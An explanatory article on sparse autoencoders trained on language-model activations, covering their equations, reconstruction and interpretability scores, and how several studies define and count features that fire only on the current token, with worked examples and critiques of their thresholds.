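# Token-identity features in sparse autoencoders and designs that add a per-token lookup table

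## What a sparse autoencoder does and how it is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a long vector of numbers from some point in the language model's computation and rebuilds it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and hope each one stands for something a person can recognise. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

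Joseph Bloom trained a set of SAEs on GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the website Neuronpedia has a page for each of their features. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) labelled the first 21 features of the layer 8 SAE by hand. According to their labels, feature 12 fires on "told", feature 14 on "example" and feature 16 on "With".

By layer 8 the model has had several layers in which to combine "told" with the text before it, and anyone can see that the word is "told" without looking inside the model. Why, then, does training produce entries like these? Dooms and Wilhelm think they take up room that features about context could have used, and built an autoencoder that keeps token information in a separate table.

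### What an activation contains

GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Each token has a learned vector of 768 numbers, its embedding. The layers then revise the vector at every position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: each layer reads from it and adds its output back, so that at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. For position $t$ after $\ell$ layers,

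$$x_t = e_t + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \left( a_{t,j} + m_{t,j} \right)$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the current token, $a_{t,j}$ is what the attention heads of layer $j$ add and $m_{t,j}$ is what its feed-forward block adds. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position, which the formula leaves out.) The vector $x_t$ at one position and one layer is an activation.

A feed-forward block works on one position at a time, so on its own it could only add information derived from the token already there. Attention heads copy information from the residual stream of one token into that of another, and in models of this kind a head can draw on the current position and all the preceding ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). In "The minister told", the 768 numbers in the activation at "told" therefore combine the embedding of "told", whatever attention has carried over from "The minister", and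 whatever the feed-forward blocks have computed from the two. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, which is a reason to expect the current token to remain detectable in later layers, though they also see hints that some components do delete information.

### The equations

Examining the numbers in such a vector, or individual neurons, one at a time usually doesn't reveal what the vector represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. This works if only a few features are present at once. An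 SAE is an attempt to recover the features' directions.

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $n$ features, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. The encoder computes how strongly each feature fires, and the decoder turns those strengths back into an activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}} \right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

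Here $z$ is a list of $n$ feature strengths and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a feature fires when its entry in $z$ is above zero. Each of the $n$ rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one feature's encoder vector, and the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one number per feature, which makes that feature more or less likely to fire. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a single vector of $d$ numbers added to every reconstruction.

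Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, and it pushes most strengths to zero. Decoder vectors normally have length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the decoder vectors to match.

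Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and imposed sparsity directly. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left( W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) \right)$$

The loss is then the squared error alone.

In a small example, the activation is $x = (3, 1)$, where the first number reflects that the current token is "told" and the second that the passage is a news report. The dictionary has three features with decoder vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder vectors are the same, and all biases are zero. The dot products of $x$ with the encoder vectors are 3, 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so $z = (3, 1, 0)$, and the decoder returns $3 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0, 1) = (3, 1)$, which reconstructs $x$ exactly using two features.

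With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is nevertheless 0.80, all of it from the penalty. If the two strengths drop to 2.9 and 0.9, the squared error rises to 0.02 but the penalty falls to 0.76, for a total of 0.78. Training therefore settles on strengths that are slightly too small. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer TopK, which has no such penalty. But when $k$ is too low, TopK loses part of the input. With $k = 1$, it keeps only the strength of 3, so the reconstruction is $(3, 0)$, which retains the token but not the news report.

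### Width and the active budget

If we add a fourth feature to the example, with a decoder vector of about $(0.95, 0.32)$ that points in the same direction as $x$, its strength is 3.16 and TopK picks it over the others. This single active feature rebuilds the activation exactly. It would mean something like "'told' in a news report". The improvement comes entirely from the longer dictionary, since the number of features that may be active is still one.

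An SAE has two limited resources. The first is its width $n$, the total number of features, which researchers often give as an expansion factor, $n / d$. Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small SAEs* lists an expansion factor of 32 for the GPT-2 dictionaries, which makes $32 \times 768 = 24{,}576$ features, about half the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, or 1 to 256 times the dimension of their activations, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. A wider SAE needs more memory and computation, since each feature has an encoder vector, a decoder vector and usually a bias. Training also leaves some features dead, meaning that they never or almost never fire, so part of the width is wasted. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-feature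 SAE, which used them.

The other resource is the number of features that may be active at one position. Its usual measure is $L_0$, the average count of non-zero strengths over $T$ positions:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[z_{t,i} > 0]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if feature $i$ fires at position $t$ and 0 otherwise. The gap between the two quantities is enormous in practice. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with an SAE of about 131,000 features in which 51 on average were active at a time.

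Designs differ mainly in how they allocate this budget of active features. A ReLU SAE has no fixed budget, and the researcher can only control $L_0$ indirectly through $\lambda$. TopK gives every position the same $k$. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of positions, so a complicated position can have more active features than a simple one while the average stays fixed. JumpReLU learns a threshold that a feature's strength must exceed for the feature to count as active. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used JumpReLU for their public SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models. For some layers of those models, the release includes sweeps over both width and $L_0$, with widths of up to a million (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*).

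$L_0$ equals the sum of the firing rates of all $n$ features, where a feature's firing rate is the share of positions at which it is active. Neuronpedia lists a firing rate of 0.042% for the "told" feature, or about one token in 2,400. The feature therefore takes up one of the 24,576 places in the dictionary but adds only 0.00042 to $L_0$. A feature for the comma would also take up one place, but it would add much more to $L_0$ because it would be active more often.

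### Scoring the reconstruction

Two scores recur in comparisons of SAEs, and both come in several versions under similar names. The first is normalised reconstruction error, which divides the error by some measure of the activation's size so that layers with large activations do not look worse merely for being large. Dooms and Wilhelm define it as a ratio of lengths:

$$\mathrm{NMSE}(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

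Despite the abbreviation, which stands for normalised mean squared error, nothing here is squared in the ordinary sense. *REINS* (2026), like Gao and colleagues, does use squares, and divides by the error that would result from always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

In the example with $k = 1$, the ratio of lengths is $1 / \sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, while the squared ratio is 0.10 for the same reconstruction. Subtracting the mean also changes the number, because a large component shared by all activations makes them look easy to reconstruct. Figures from different works can be compared only if they use the same formula.

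Reconstruction error also treats every direction in the activation alike, whether or not the language model makes any use of it. The second score looks at the model's predictions instead. Cross-entropy is a language model's ordinary training loss: the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The test runs the model once normally and once with $\hat{x}$ put in place of $x$, and added cross-entropy is the fractional rise:

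$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{added}} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

If the normal loss is 3.00 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.15, the added cross-entropy is 0.15 / 3.00 = 0.05. Some papers, including *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), report the difference without dividing, which is 0.15 in this example.

A third variant, loss recovered, puts the same result on a scale where 0 is the damage from replacing the activation with zeros and 1 is no damage. It makes an SAE look better than the other variants do, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If the loss with zeros were 10, the SAE above would have recovered 98%. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that SAE's reconstructions inserted predicted text only about as well as a model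 trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

These scores are hard to interpret without $L_0$, because allowing more active features almost always improves them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) says that comparisons should match average sparsity, training data, and how the reconstruction goes back into the model. Researchers usually train several SAEs of each design at different sparsities and compare the curves of score against $L_0$.

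A better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction may not mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate feature for every possible activation, but it would explain nothing. There is also evidence of the problem at realistic sizes. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran more than 200 SAEs through eight tests. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse than its rivals on the standard sparsity and reconstruction measures but clearly better at keeping separate concepts in separate features.

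### Scoring the features

Researchers also check whether a person could make sense of the features. Because there are thousands or millions of them, language models do most of this checking. In automated interpretability scoring, one model reads passages in which a feature fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then receives only the description and predicts where the feature fires in other passages. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

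For features like "told", it matters what the model is asked to predict. Paulo and colleagues use two tests. In detection, the model judges whether a whole passage makes the feature fire, and in fuzzing, it judges whether someone has marked the right tokens within a passage. They warn that a description that names the right tokens but ignores the context can still do well on fuzzing while doing comparatively badly on detection, especially if the tokens are common.

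Gao and colleagues describe a similar failure in an older scoring method. One feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly because it covered every case in which the feature fired, and the method gave little weight to the many other instances of "stop" in which it did not. The same kind of confusion could arise in the layer 8 dictionary, where Neuronpedia lists feature 12, for "told", and feature 570, which an automated description assigns to the phrase "was told". Feature 12 raises the model's probability of " reporters", " me" and " us" as the next token, and feature 570 raises that of " by" and " beforehand".

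## What counts as a token-identity feature

If these labels are right, feature 12 fires at "told" whatever comes before it, while feature 570 also needs the word "was". Only feature 12 would then be a token-identity feature, because once we know the current token, the earlier text barely helps predict whether the feature fires.

To put a number on this, let $r_i(v)$ be the share of token $v$'s occurrences at which feature $i$ fires. An activation depends only on the current token and what precedes it, so if a feature fires at one "told" and is silent at another, the earlier text must account for the difference. Averaging $r_i$ over the positions where the feature fires gives

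$$s_i = \sum_v P(v \mid i \text{ fires})\; r_i(v)$$

Pick a random position where the feature fires, then pick another occurrence of the same token at random: $s_i$ is the chance that the feature fires there too. Suppose that "told" occurs 415 times in a million tokens, and that feature 12 fires 420 times, 410 of them at "told". Its score is about 0.96. If feature 570 fires at 40 of the same 415 occurrences and nowhere else, its score is about 0.10. A token-identity feature has a score close to 1 and is silent on most of the vocabulary. (Without the second condition, a feature that fired at every position would qualify.)

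The average covers only the positions where the feature fires, because most features are inactive at almost all positions. Predicting that feature 570 never fires would be right 99.996% of the time, so an average over all positions would make context look irrelevant to nearly every feature in the dictionary.

### From one token to context alone

Features vary in how much they depend on the current token and how much on context. The first three examples below come from Dooms and Wilhelm's hand labels for the GPT-2 layer 8 dictionary, and the other two come from the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied.

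| Kind of feature | Example | What decides whether it fires |
|---|---|---|
| One token | "told" | The current token |
| A set of tokens | "weeks", "months", "years" | The current token |
| A bigram | "s" after a number, as in "20s" | The current token and the one before it |
| A token in context | "<" in HTML | The current token and the kind of text |
| Context alone | DNA sequences | The kind of text |

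A token-identity feature can fire on a single token, such as "told", or on several, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". In both cases, the current token alone is enough to predict when the feature fires. The tokens don't need to have anything in common. For example, Dooms and Wilhelm's feature 20 fires on "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf".

Bigram features and token-in-context features are context features, although they also depend on the current token. A feature can also depend on context alone when that context is only one word. For example, Dooms and Wilhelm's feature 3 fires on the token after "sorry" or "apologize". They list it as a collection of bigrams, but the earlier word determines whether it fires. The current token is a poor guide because almost any token can follow "sorry".

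### What the strongest examples leave out

People and language models usually label a feature by reading the passages in which it fires most strongly. If the marked token in all of them is "told", then the token is nearly always "told" when the feature fires strongly. The definition, however, depends on how often the feature fires when the token is "told". These passages can't show that, because they include no cases where "told" occurs and the feature doesn't fire.

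A feature that fires on "Gate" only after "Golden" has strongest examples that all contain "Golden Gate". A feature that fires on every "Gate" might too, if the bridge accounts for most uses of the word in the corpus or if the feature fires a little more strongly there. To tell the two features apart, we need passages that use "Gate" in other contexts, such as "Gate 14" at an airport. In the example from Gao and colleagues, the description "stop" scored high because the evidence lacked passages that used "stop" in other contexts.

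Dooms and Wilhelm use a quicker check. They take a feature's strongest example and run the model on its last token alone, then on the last two tokens, then three, recording the lengths at which the feature first fires and reaches 90% of its maximum. A feature for every "Gate" would fire at length one, and a feature for "Golden Gate" at length two. The check shows how much text is enough to make the feature fire in its strongest example. The feature might not fire on the same tokens in other contexts, so it's worth counting occurrences in ordinary text as well.

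Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They inserted three of a feature's strongest tokens into ordinary text and measured how far its activation rose, in standard deviations. They called the feature "token-driven" if the rise was at least 0.8, partially or weakly token-driven if it was between 0.2 and 0.8, and context-dependent if it was below 0.2. Across their 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features were at least weakly token-driven.

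These grades are looser than the definition above because Ma and colleagues also inserted bigrams, trigrams, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them, then graded each feature by whichever insertion had the largest effect. The "Golden Gate" feature could therefore count as token-driven. This hardly matters for their question of whether a feature tracks reasoning or only the wording that goes with it, since a stock phrase isn't reasoning either.

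A feature's strongest examples also don't represent all the places where it fires. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in their one-layer model. When it was barely active, only 25% of the tokens it fired on were Arabic, compared with 98% when its strength was above 5. For their human ratings, they therefore sampled passages from eleven bands of strength between zero and the maximum. This corrects the bias towards strong firings but still leaves out the positions where the feature is silent.

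A definition that uses only the strongest examples has the same problems. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a single-token feature from the 20 tokens that activate it most. One token, including its variants in case and spacing, must make up at least 60% of the 20, and the second-highest activation must be at least 30% below the highest. A feature for "the" in mathematical text could easily meet the first condition. The second could exclude a perfect token-identity feature. If the 20 tokens are separate occurrences in text, as the first condition suggests, a feature that fires equally strongly at every "told" has no gap between its two highest activations.

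### The many features for "the"

Feature 341 in Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, which has 512 features, fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose. Most of its strongest examples would be "the", so a hurried reader might label it "the word 'the'". But it isn't a token-identity feature, because it depends on mathematical context and "the" is common in all kinds of text. It also fires on "special" and "this". Like "the", these words come before noun phrases, and the feature helps predict mathematical ones by raising the probability of words like "denominator" and "latter". Comparing how often it fires on "the" inside and outside mathematical text would show whether it meets the definition.

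Larger dictionaries split the features for a token more finely by context. A dictionary with 16,384 features has one for "the" in machine learning text, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely as the next token. An even larger dictionary has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such features may form a two-dimensional family, with the token as one coordinate and the context as the other. Even a feature that looks like a pure token detector may be a coarse version of such a family. In a small dictionary, one feature seems to fire on every " P" that begins a word, as in " Pattern", but larger dictionaries have many features for " P", each active in different contexts.

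In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) propose a design that keeps some features stable across neighbouring tokens, and they argue that ordinary SAEs favour shallow patterns. As evidence, they searched the feature descriptions in a public dictionary for layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and listed 58 features that they say activate specifically on the word "the". This list is harder to judge because it gives only feature numbers. The 58 features could be duplicates that fire at the same places, or they could fire on "the" in different contexts, as in the one-layer model.

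The second possibility, that the features cover different contexts, is more likely, because 58 features firing together at every "the" would use too many of the few features that can be active at once. Recording which of the 58 fire at each of a few thousand occurrences of "the" would test this. Duplicates would fire together and have similar decoder vectors, while features for different contexts would mostly fire at different occurrences. In the latter case, these are token-in-context features, and the list is weaker evidence of shallowness than it looks, because each feature carries some information about the passage even if its description mentions only the word.

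A description can also make a token-identity feature sound as if it depends on context. Bhalla and colleagues' opening example of a shallow feature, from a different dictionary, has the description "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". English capitalises "The" mostly at the start of a sentence, so the position can mostly be inferred from the token. If the feature fires on nearly every capitalised "The", it is a token-identity feature.

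### Detecting a token and promoting a token

A feature's encoder and decoder vectors are separate, so it can promote a token as the next output without ever firing on it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives examples from the Gemma 2 models. It uses the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix, to find the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most. For a feature in layer 8, these include variants of "primary", and the feature also fires on "primary". For a feature in layer 22, they are variants of "hair", but the feature fires most strongly on other tokens.

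The two features behave differently when researchers turn them up. The "hair" feature, at a moderate setting, led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. The "primary" feature had no useful effect at low settings, and at a high setting it made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". That feature's decoder vector seems to carry the information that the current token is "primary", and later layers use it to predict what follows.

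Arad and colleagues measured this distinction with two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's strongest-firing tokens that are also among its 20 promoted tokens. The output score measures how much the promoted tokens gain when the feature is turned up after a neutral prompt. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Few features scored high on both.

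But a feature can detect a particular token and still have a low input score. The "told" feature in GPT-2 promotes words that come after "told", such as " reporters". If "told" itself is not among the 20 tokens it promotes most, its input score is zero, even if it fires at every "told" in the corpus. The score also doesn't show whether the "hair" feature depends on context. That feature is a token-identity feature for "curly" if it fires at every "curly" and almost nowhere else, but a context feature if it fires wherever someone's head is being described. Telling which it is requires counting the current tokens at which it fires and how often it is silent at those same tokens.

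Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, test a feature's encoder and decoder separately, without using any text. They multiply the encoder vector by every token's embedding to see which tokens should switch the feature on, and the decoder vector by the output matrix to see which tokens the feature promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the first layers had a coherent group of tokens on the encoder side, but almost none did after the first third of the network. On the decoder side, the share of features with a coherent group rose from near zero to over half at the last layer. In Gemma 2, which uses one matrix for both embedding and output, the two tests gave similar results, so they are less useful there for telling detection from promotion.

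The encoder test has another weakness in deep layers. It compares the feature with the token's original embedding, but the encoder reads an activation that many layers have revised. A late feature could detect "told" from something those layers computed about the word and still fail the test. Counting where the feature fires avoids this problem but requires running the model on a lot of text.

For the same reason, a list of a feature's strongest examples is incomplete even as a description. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that combining input and output descriptions captured a feature more faithfully than the usual method of describing its strongest examples.

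### Strength, and where to draw the line

So far this section has considered only whether a feature fires, not how strongly. Suppose a feature fires at every "Gate", with a strength of 10 after "Golden" and 2 in most other places. Its score is 1, because the token alone predicts that it fires. But its strength also carries information about the previous word, and this affects the reconstruction because the decoder adds five times as much of the feature's direction after "Golden". The strongest examples would all contain "Golden Gate", as for the bigram feature. The lengthening check distinguishes the two features, because this one first fires at length one and reaches 90% of its maximum only at length two. A plot of its strength at every "Gate", grouped by the preceding word, would show the full dependence on that word.

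Whether a feature is a token-identity feature depends on how strong an activation must be to count as firing. Dooms and Wilhelm recommend ignoring weak activations, because these usually mean that the input has little in common with the feature's encoder vector. Suppose a feature fires on every "gate" token, but its activation exceeds 3 only after "Golden". If 5% of "gate" tokens follow "Golden", a threshold of 3 lowers the feature's score from 1 to 0.05.

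The score also depends on the choice of text. In a collection of San Francisco travel guides, nearly every "Gate" follows "Golden", so even the strict bigram feature would score close to 1. The definition also doesn't limit how many tokens a set can contain. Arabic characters are usually recognizable without context, so a feature that fired on all of them would pass, though most people would say that it detects a language.

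Whether a feature counts as a token-identity feature is therefore a matter of degree, and any count depends on the criteria the researcher chooses. In the GPT-2 small dictionaries, Cho and colleagues found 7,171 single-token features with their loosest criteria and 148 with their strictest. Much of the drop came from requiring the token to be a complete word, which cut the count from 4,227 to 364 at one setting of the other thresholds.

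## How many features only track the current token

Estimates for GPT-2 small range from about 1% to 45% of features. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in the public dictionaries reconstruct common single tokens. Cho and colleagues, who analysed 3.9 million features from six language models, put the share of single-token features in GPT-2 small at 1.48%. Both used the dictionaries that Joseph Bloom trained, so the difference must come from how they counted single-token features.

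### Feeding the model one token at a time

Dooms and Wilhelm give the model only the beginning-of-sequence marker and one token, pass the activation through the SAE's encoder, and record which features fire. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary shows which tokens can activate each feature without any context. The test takes little compute even for a large vocabulary. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned 255,994 tokens this way in Google's Gemma 2 2B, running the model on about half a million token positions. Neuronpedia used text with 4.7 million token positions to find examples for the same SAEs.

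In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, 76% of features fired on at least one token presented on its own. This overcounts token-identity features, because a feature that fires on a lone token may fire on quite different tokens in ordinary text. Dooms and Wilhelm report that, of these features, 39% "matched the top unigram activation" and 66% "matched at least one". They don't define "matched" in the paper, but in a post about the same work they cite the figures as evidence that the tokens that activate a feature on their own predict which tokens it fires on in longer prompts. So a feature probably counts as matched if the tokens it fires on in longer prompts agree with the lone token that activates it most strongly (the 39%) or with any lone token that activates it (the 66%).

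The 39% and 66% are shares of the 76%. As shares of the whole dictionary, they are

$$0.76 \times 0.39 \approx 0.30 \qquad\qquad 0.76 \times 0.66 \approx 0.50$$

On this reading, 30 of every 100 features fire in text on the token that activates them most strongly in isolation, and another 20 fire in text on another token from their list. Of the rest, 26 fire on at least one isolated token but on different tokens in text, and 24 don't fire on any isolated token. Dooms and Wilhelm don't show how they got 35% to 45%, but the range falls between the 30% in the first group and the 50% in the first two combined. It may be a rough middle value, or it may also cover other layers.

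The group of 26 shows how the test can mislead. An isolated token always comes right after the marker, which is an unusual position, and Dooms and Wilhelm warn that a positional bias may make a feature respond too readily to single tokens. Some of these firings may also be weak, since Dooms and Wilhelm give no minimum strength for the 76%.

Even a match doesn't establish that context is irrelevant. Suppose a feature for "the" in mathematical prose also fires weakly on "the" alone. It would count as a match because "the" is the token it fires on in text, even if it never fired on "the" in a cookery book. The test can also miss a token-identity feature if a token's activation at the start of a text differs too much from its activation elsewhere.

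The test rules out features that need context to fire. Liu and colleagues found one in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B that did not activate on any of the 255,994 tokens. When they put "Despite" in front of each token and ran the scan again, 39 tokens activated it, with "soundness" and "flawless" among the strongest.

### The bigram estimate and the effect of width

Dooms and Wilhelm also estimate that almost 70% of features reconstruct common bigrams. This group must overlap with the first, since a feature that fires at every "told" also fires at "was told". If it contains all of the first group, bigrams add 25 to 35 percentage points. Bigram features depend on context, so the 70% estimates how many features respond to very local text and is weak evidence of how many ignore context altogether.

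According to the paper, 24% of layer 8 features fire on no single token, but according to the post, about 24% respond to no short n-gram of any length. Both can be true only if every feature that responds to a short phrase also responds to some token alone, in which case none of those features needs a second token to fire. The paper also mentions a test with 212,000 common n-grams of up to six tokens, but reports only that "a minority" of features responded to none of them.

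Any such estimate also depends on dictionary width. Dooms and Wilhelm ran the single-token test on GPT-2 SAEs of increasing size, counting only activations above 5. In the smallest SAEs, hardly any features responded to just one token or a small set of tokens. In medium-sized SAEs, many features responded to several tokens, and in the largest, features tended to respond to specific tokens.

In a comment on the post, one of them also measures how many features in SAEs without a lookup table resemble the token vectors learned by a tokenized SAE. In a dictionary with an expansion factor of 64, about 25% of features had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.9 with one of these vectors. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) In smaller dictionaries the share was as high as 66%. A quarter of the larger dictionary is 12,288 features, which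 is the size of an entire dictionary with an expansion factor of 16, so the number of token-like features can rise while their share falls.

The lower end of that similarity range probably includes features for sets of tokens. In GPT-2, closely related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" have similarities of 0.5 to 0.8 to each other. Dooms and Wilhelm found that most unigram features cover such tokens together, which lowers a feature's similarity to any one of them to about 0.4.

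### Labelling features by hand

Dooms and Wilhelm's labels for the first 21 features of the layer 8 dictionary can be used to check these estimates. Nine of the labels name a single token, such as "told", "Pier" or "Ste", and four name a set of tokens. If the labels are right, 13 of the 21 features, or 62%, depend only on the current token. Three others are collections of bigrams. Two combine tokens or bigrams with information that attention brings in from earlier text, two seem to depend on attention alone, and one has no clear interpretation.

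A feature's place in the dictionary is arbitrary, so the first 21 should be as good as a random sample. But with so few features, the 95% confidence interval for the 62% runs from about 41% to 79%, which includes the 50% from the single-token test and the top of the 35–45% range.

The labels may also be wrong, because Neuronpedia stores only some of the places where a feature fires. For another layer 18 feature in Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues found 45 stored examples, mostly of the word "the". In their scan, 22 isolated tokens activated the feature, none of which appeared in the stored examples. These tokens included "InThe", "inthe" and the Italian "Nella" and "Nel", which both mean "in the". Someone working from the stored examples would probably have labelled the feature "the", but the feature seems to respond to a way of expressing location in several languages.

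### Gap ratio and lexical purity

Cho and colleagues don't feed tokens to the model. They start from the $k = 20$ strongest activations that Neuronpedia lists for each feature and compute two numbers. The gap ratio compares the highest activation, $v_1$, with the second highest, $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that the most frequent token occupies, where $t_i$ is the token in place $i$ after removing differences in case and spacing:

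$$\text{purity} = \max_t \frac{\left|\{\, i : t_i = t \,\}\right|}{k}$$

They also group inflected forms, so "follows" and "followed" count as the same token. Their preferred definition of a single-token feature requires a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6 and a top token that is a complete word, identified by the space before it.

In an invented example, a feature's list has 14 places for " harbour" and its variants, four for " port" and two for " dock". Its highest activation is 10 and its second highest is 6.5. The gap is (10 − 6.5) / 10 = 0.35 and the purity is 14 / 20 = 0.70, so the feature passes. If the second activation, also at " harbour", were 9.5 instead, the gap would drop to 0.05 and the feature would fail, even though it would respond to " harbour" more consistently.

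If the list contains 20 different tokens rather than separate occurrences in text, a feature that responds strongly to " told" and only faintly to 19 unrelated tokens would pass the gap criterion, with a gap close to 1, but fail the purity criterion, with a purity of 0.05. Under either interpretation of the list, the two criteria can exclude a nearly perfect detector of a single token.

The number of features that pass in GPT-2 small depends heavily on the thresholds:

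| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete word | Features found | Share as reported | Share of all features in the 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Not required | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Not required | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Required | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Required | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

An appendix lists 12,847 features for still looser thresholds of 0.15 and 0.4, which would be 52% on the reported scale.

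Much of the drop comes from the complete-word rule, which excludes fragments of words. This exclusion makes little sense for measuring how much of a dictionary only tracks the current token, because a feature that fires at every "Ste" is as much a token-identity feature as one that fires at every "told".

The count also depends on the data. With their preferred thresholds, Cho and colleagues found 364 features in the original activation lists, which had 20 places each. When they downloaded the lists again, they found 164 features using the top 10 places and 219 using the top five. Using fewer places made the test easier to pass, so list length alone doesn't explain why the original, longer lists gave a higher count. Cho and colleagues say that the two downloads are not on a common scale.

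### A check at layer 0

Of the 364 features, 331 are in layer 0 and only one is in layer 8. But Dooms and Wilhelm labelled nine of the first 21 features in the same layer 8 dictionary as single-token features. Some of their labels may be wrong, and fragments such as "Ste" don't meet the complete-word rule, but this can hardly explain the whole difference.

Cho and colleagues' definition is narrow. Their criteria pick out only 1.35% of the features in the layer 0 dictionary, even though every feature there, apart from those for position, must depend on the current token alone. Bloom's SAEs read the residual stream before each layer, so at layer 0 an activation contains only the token's embedding and its position vector, before attention has added anything from earlier tokens.

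Not all the others are errors. The dictionary has only about half as many features as the vocabulary has tokens, so many features have to serve several unrelated tokens. The current token still explains when these features fire, but they don't fit a definition that requires one word and its variants. Cho and colleagues take the concentration in layer 0 as a sign that the model represents token identity there before attention mixes in other information. They may well be right, but a low count in a later layer is weak evidence that token-identity features are rare there.

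### Is the gap threshold conservative?

Cho and colleagues call their thresholds conservative and support this with a null model, which estimates what chance alone would produce. They draw 20 random activation values from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to divide a total into random shares, and calculate the gap. The 99th percentile of the gap is 0.77, and they consider 0.3 safe because it is well below that.

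This gets the logic backwards. A threshold protects against chance only if random values rarely exceed it, so a conservative threshold would be above 0.77. How many random lists exceed 0.3 depends on the version of the distribution. In the simplest, where every way of dividing the total is equally likely, the probability that 20 values have a gap of at least $g$ is

$$P(\text{gap} \ge g) = \prod_{i=2}^{20} \frac{i}{\,i + \frac{g}{1-g}\,}$$

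For $g = 0.3$, this is about 0.35, so roughly one random list in three would pass. In this version the 99th percentile is about 0.68, so Cho and colleagues' null model seems to produce larger gaps. Raising the threshold to 0.77 wouldn't help either, because the highest gap ratio they report for GemmaScope, Google's SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, is 0.76.

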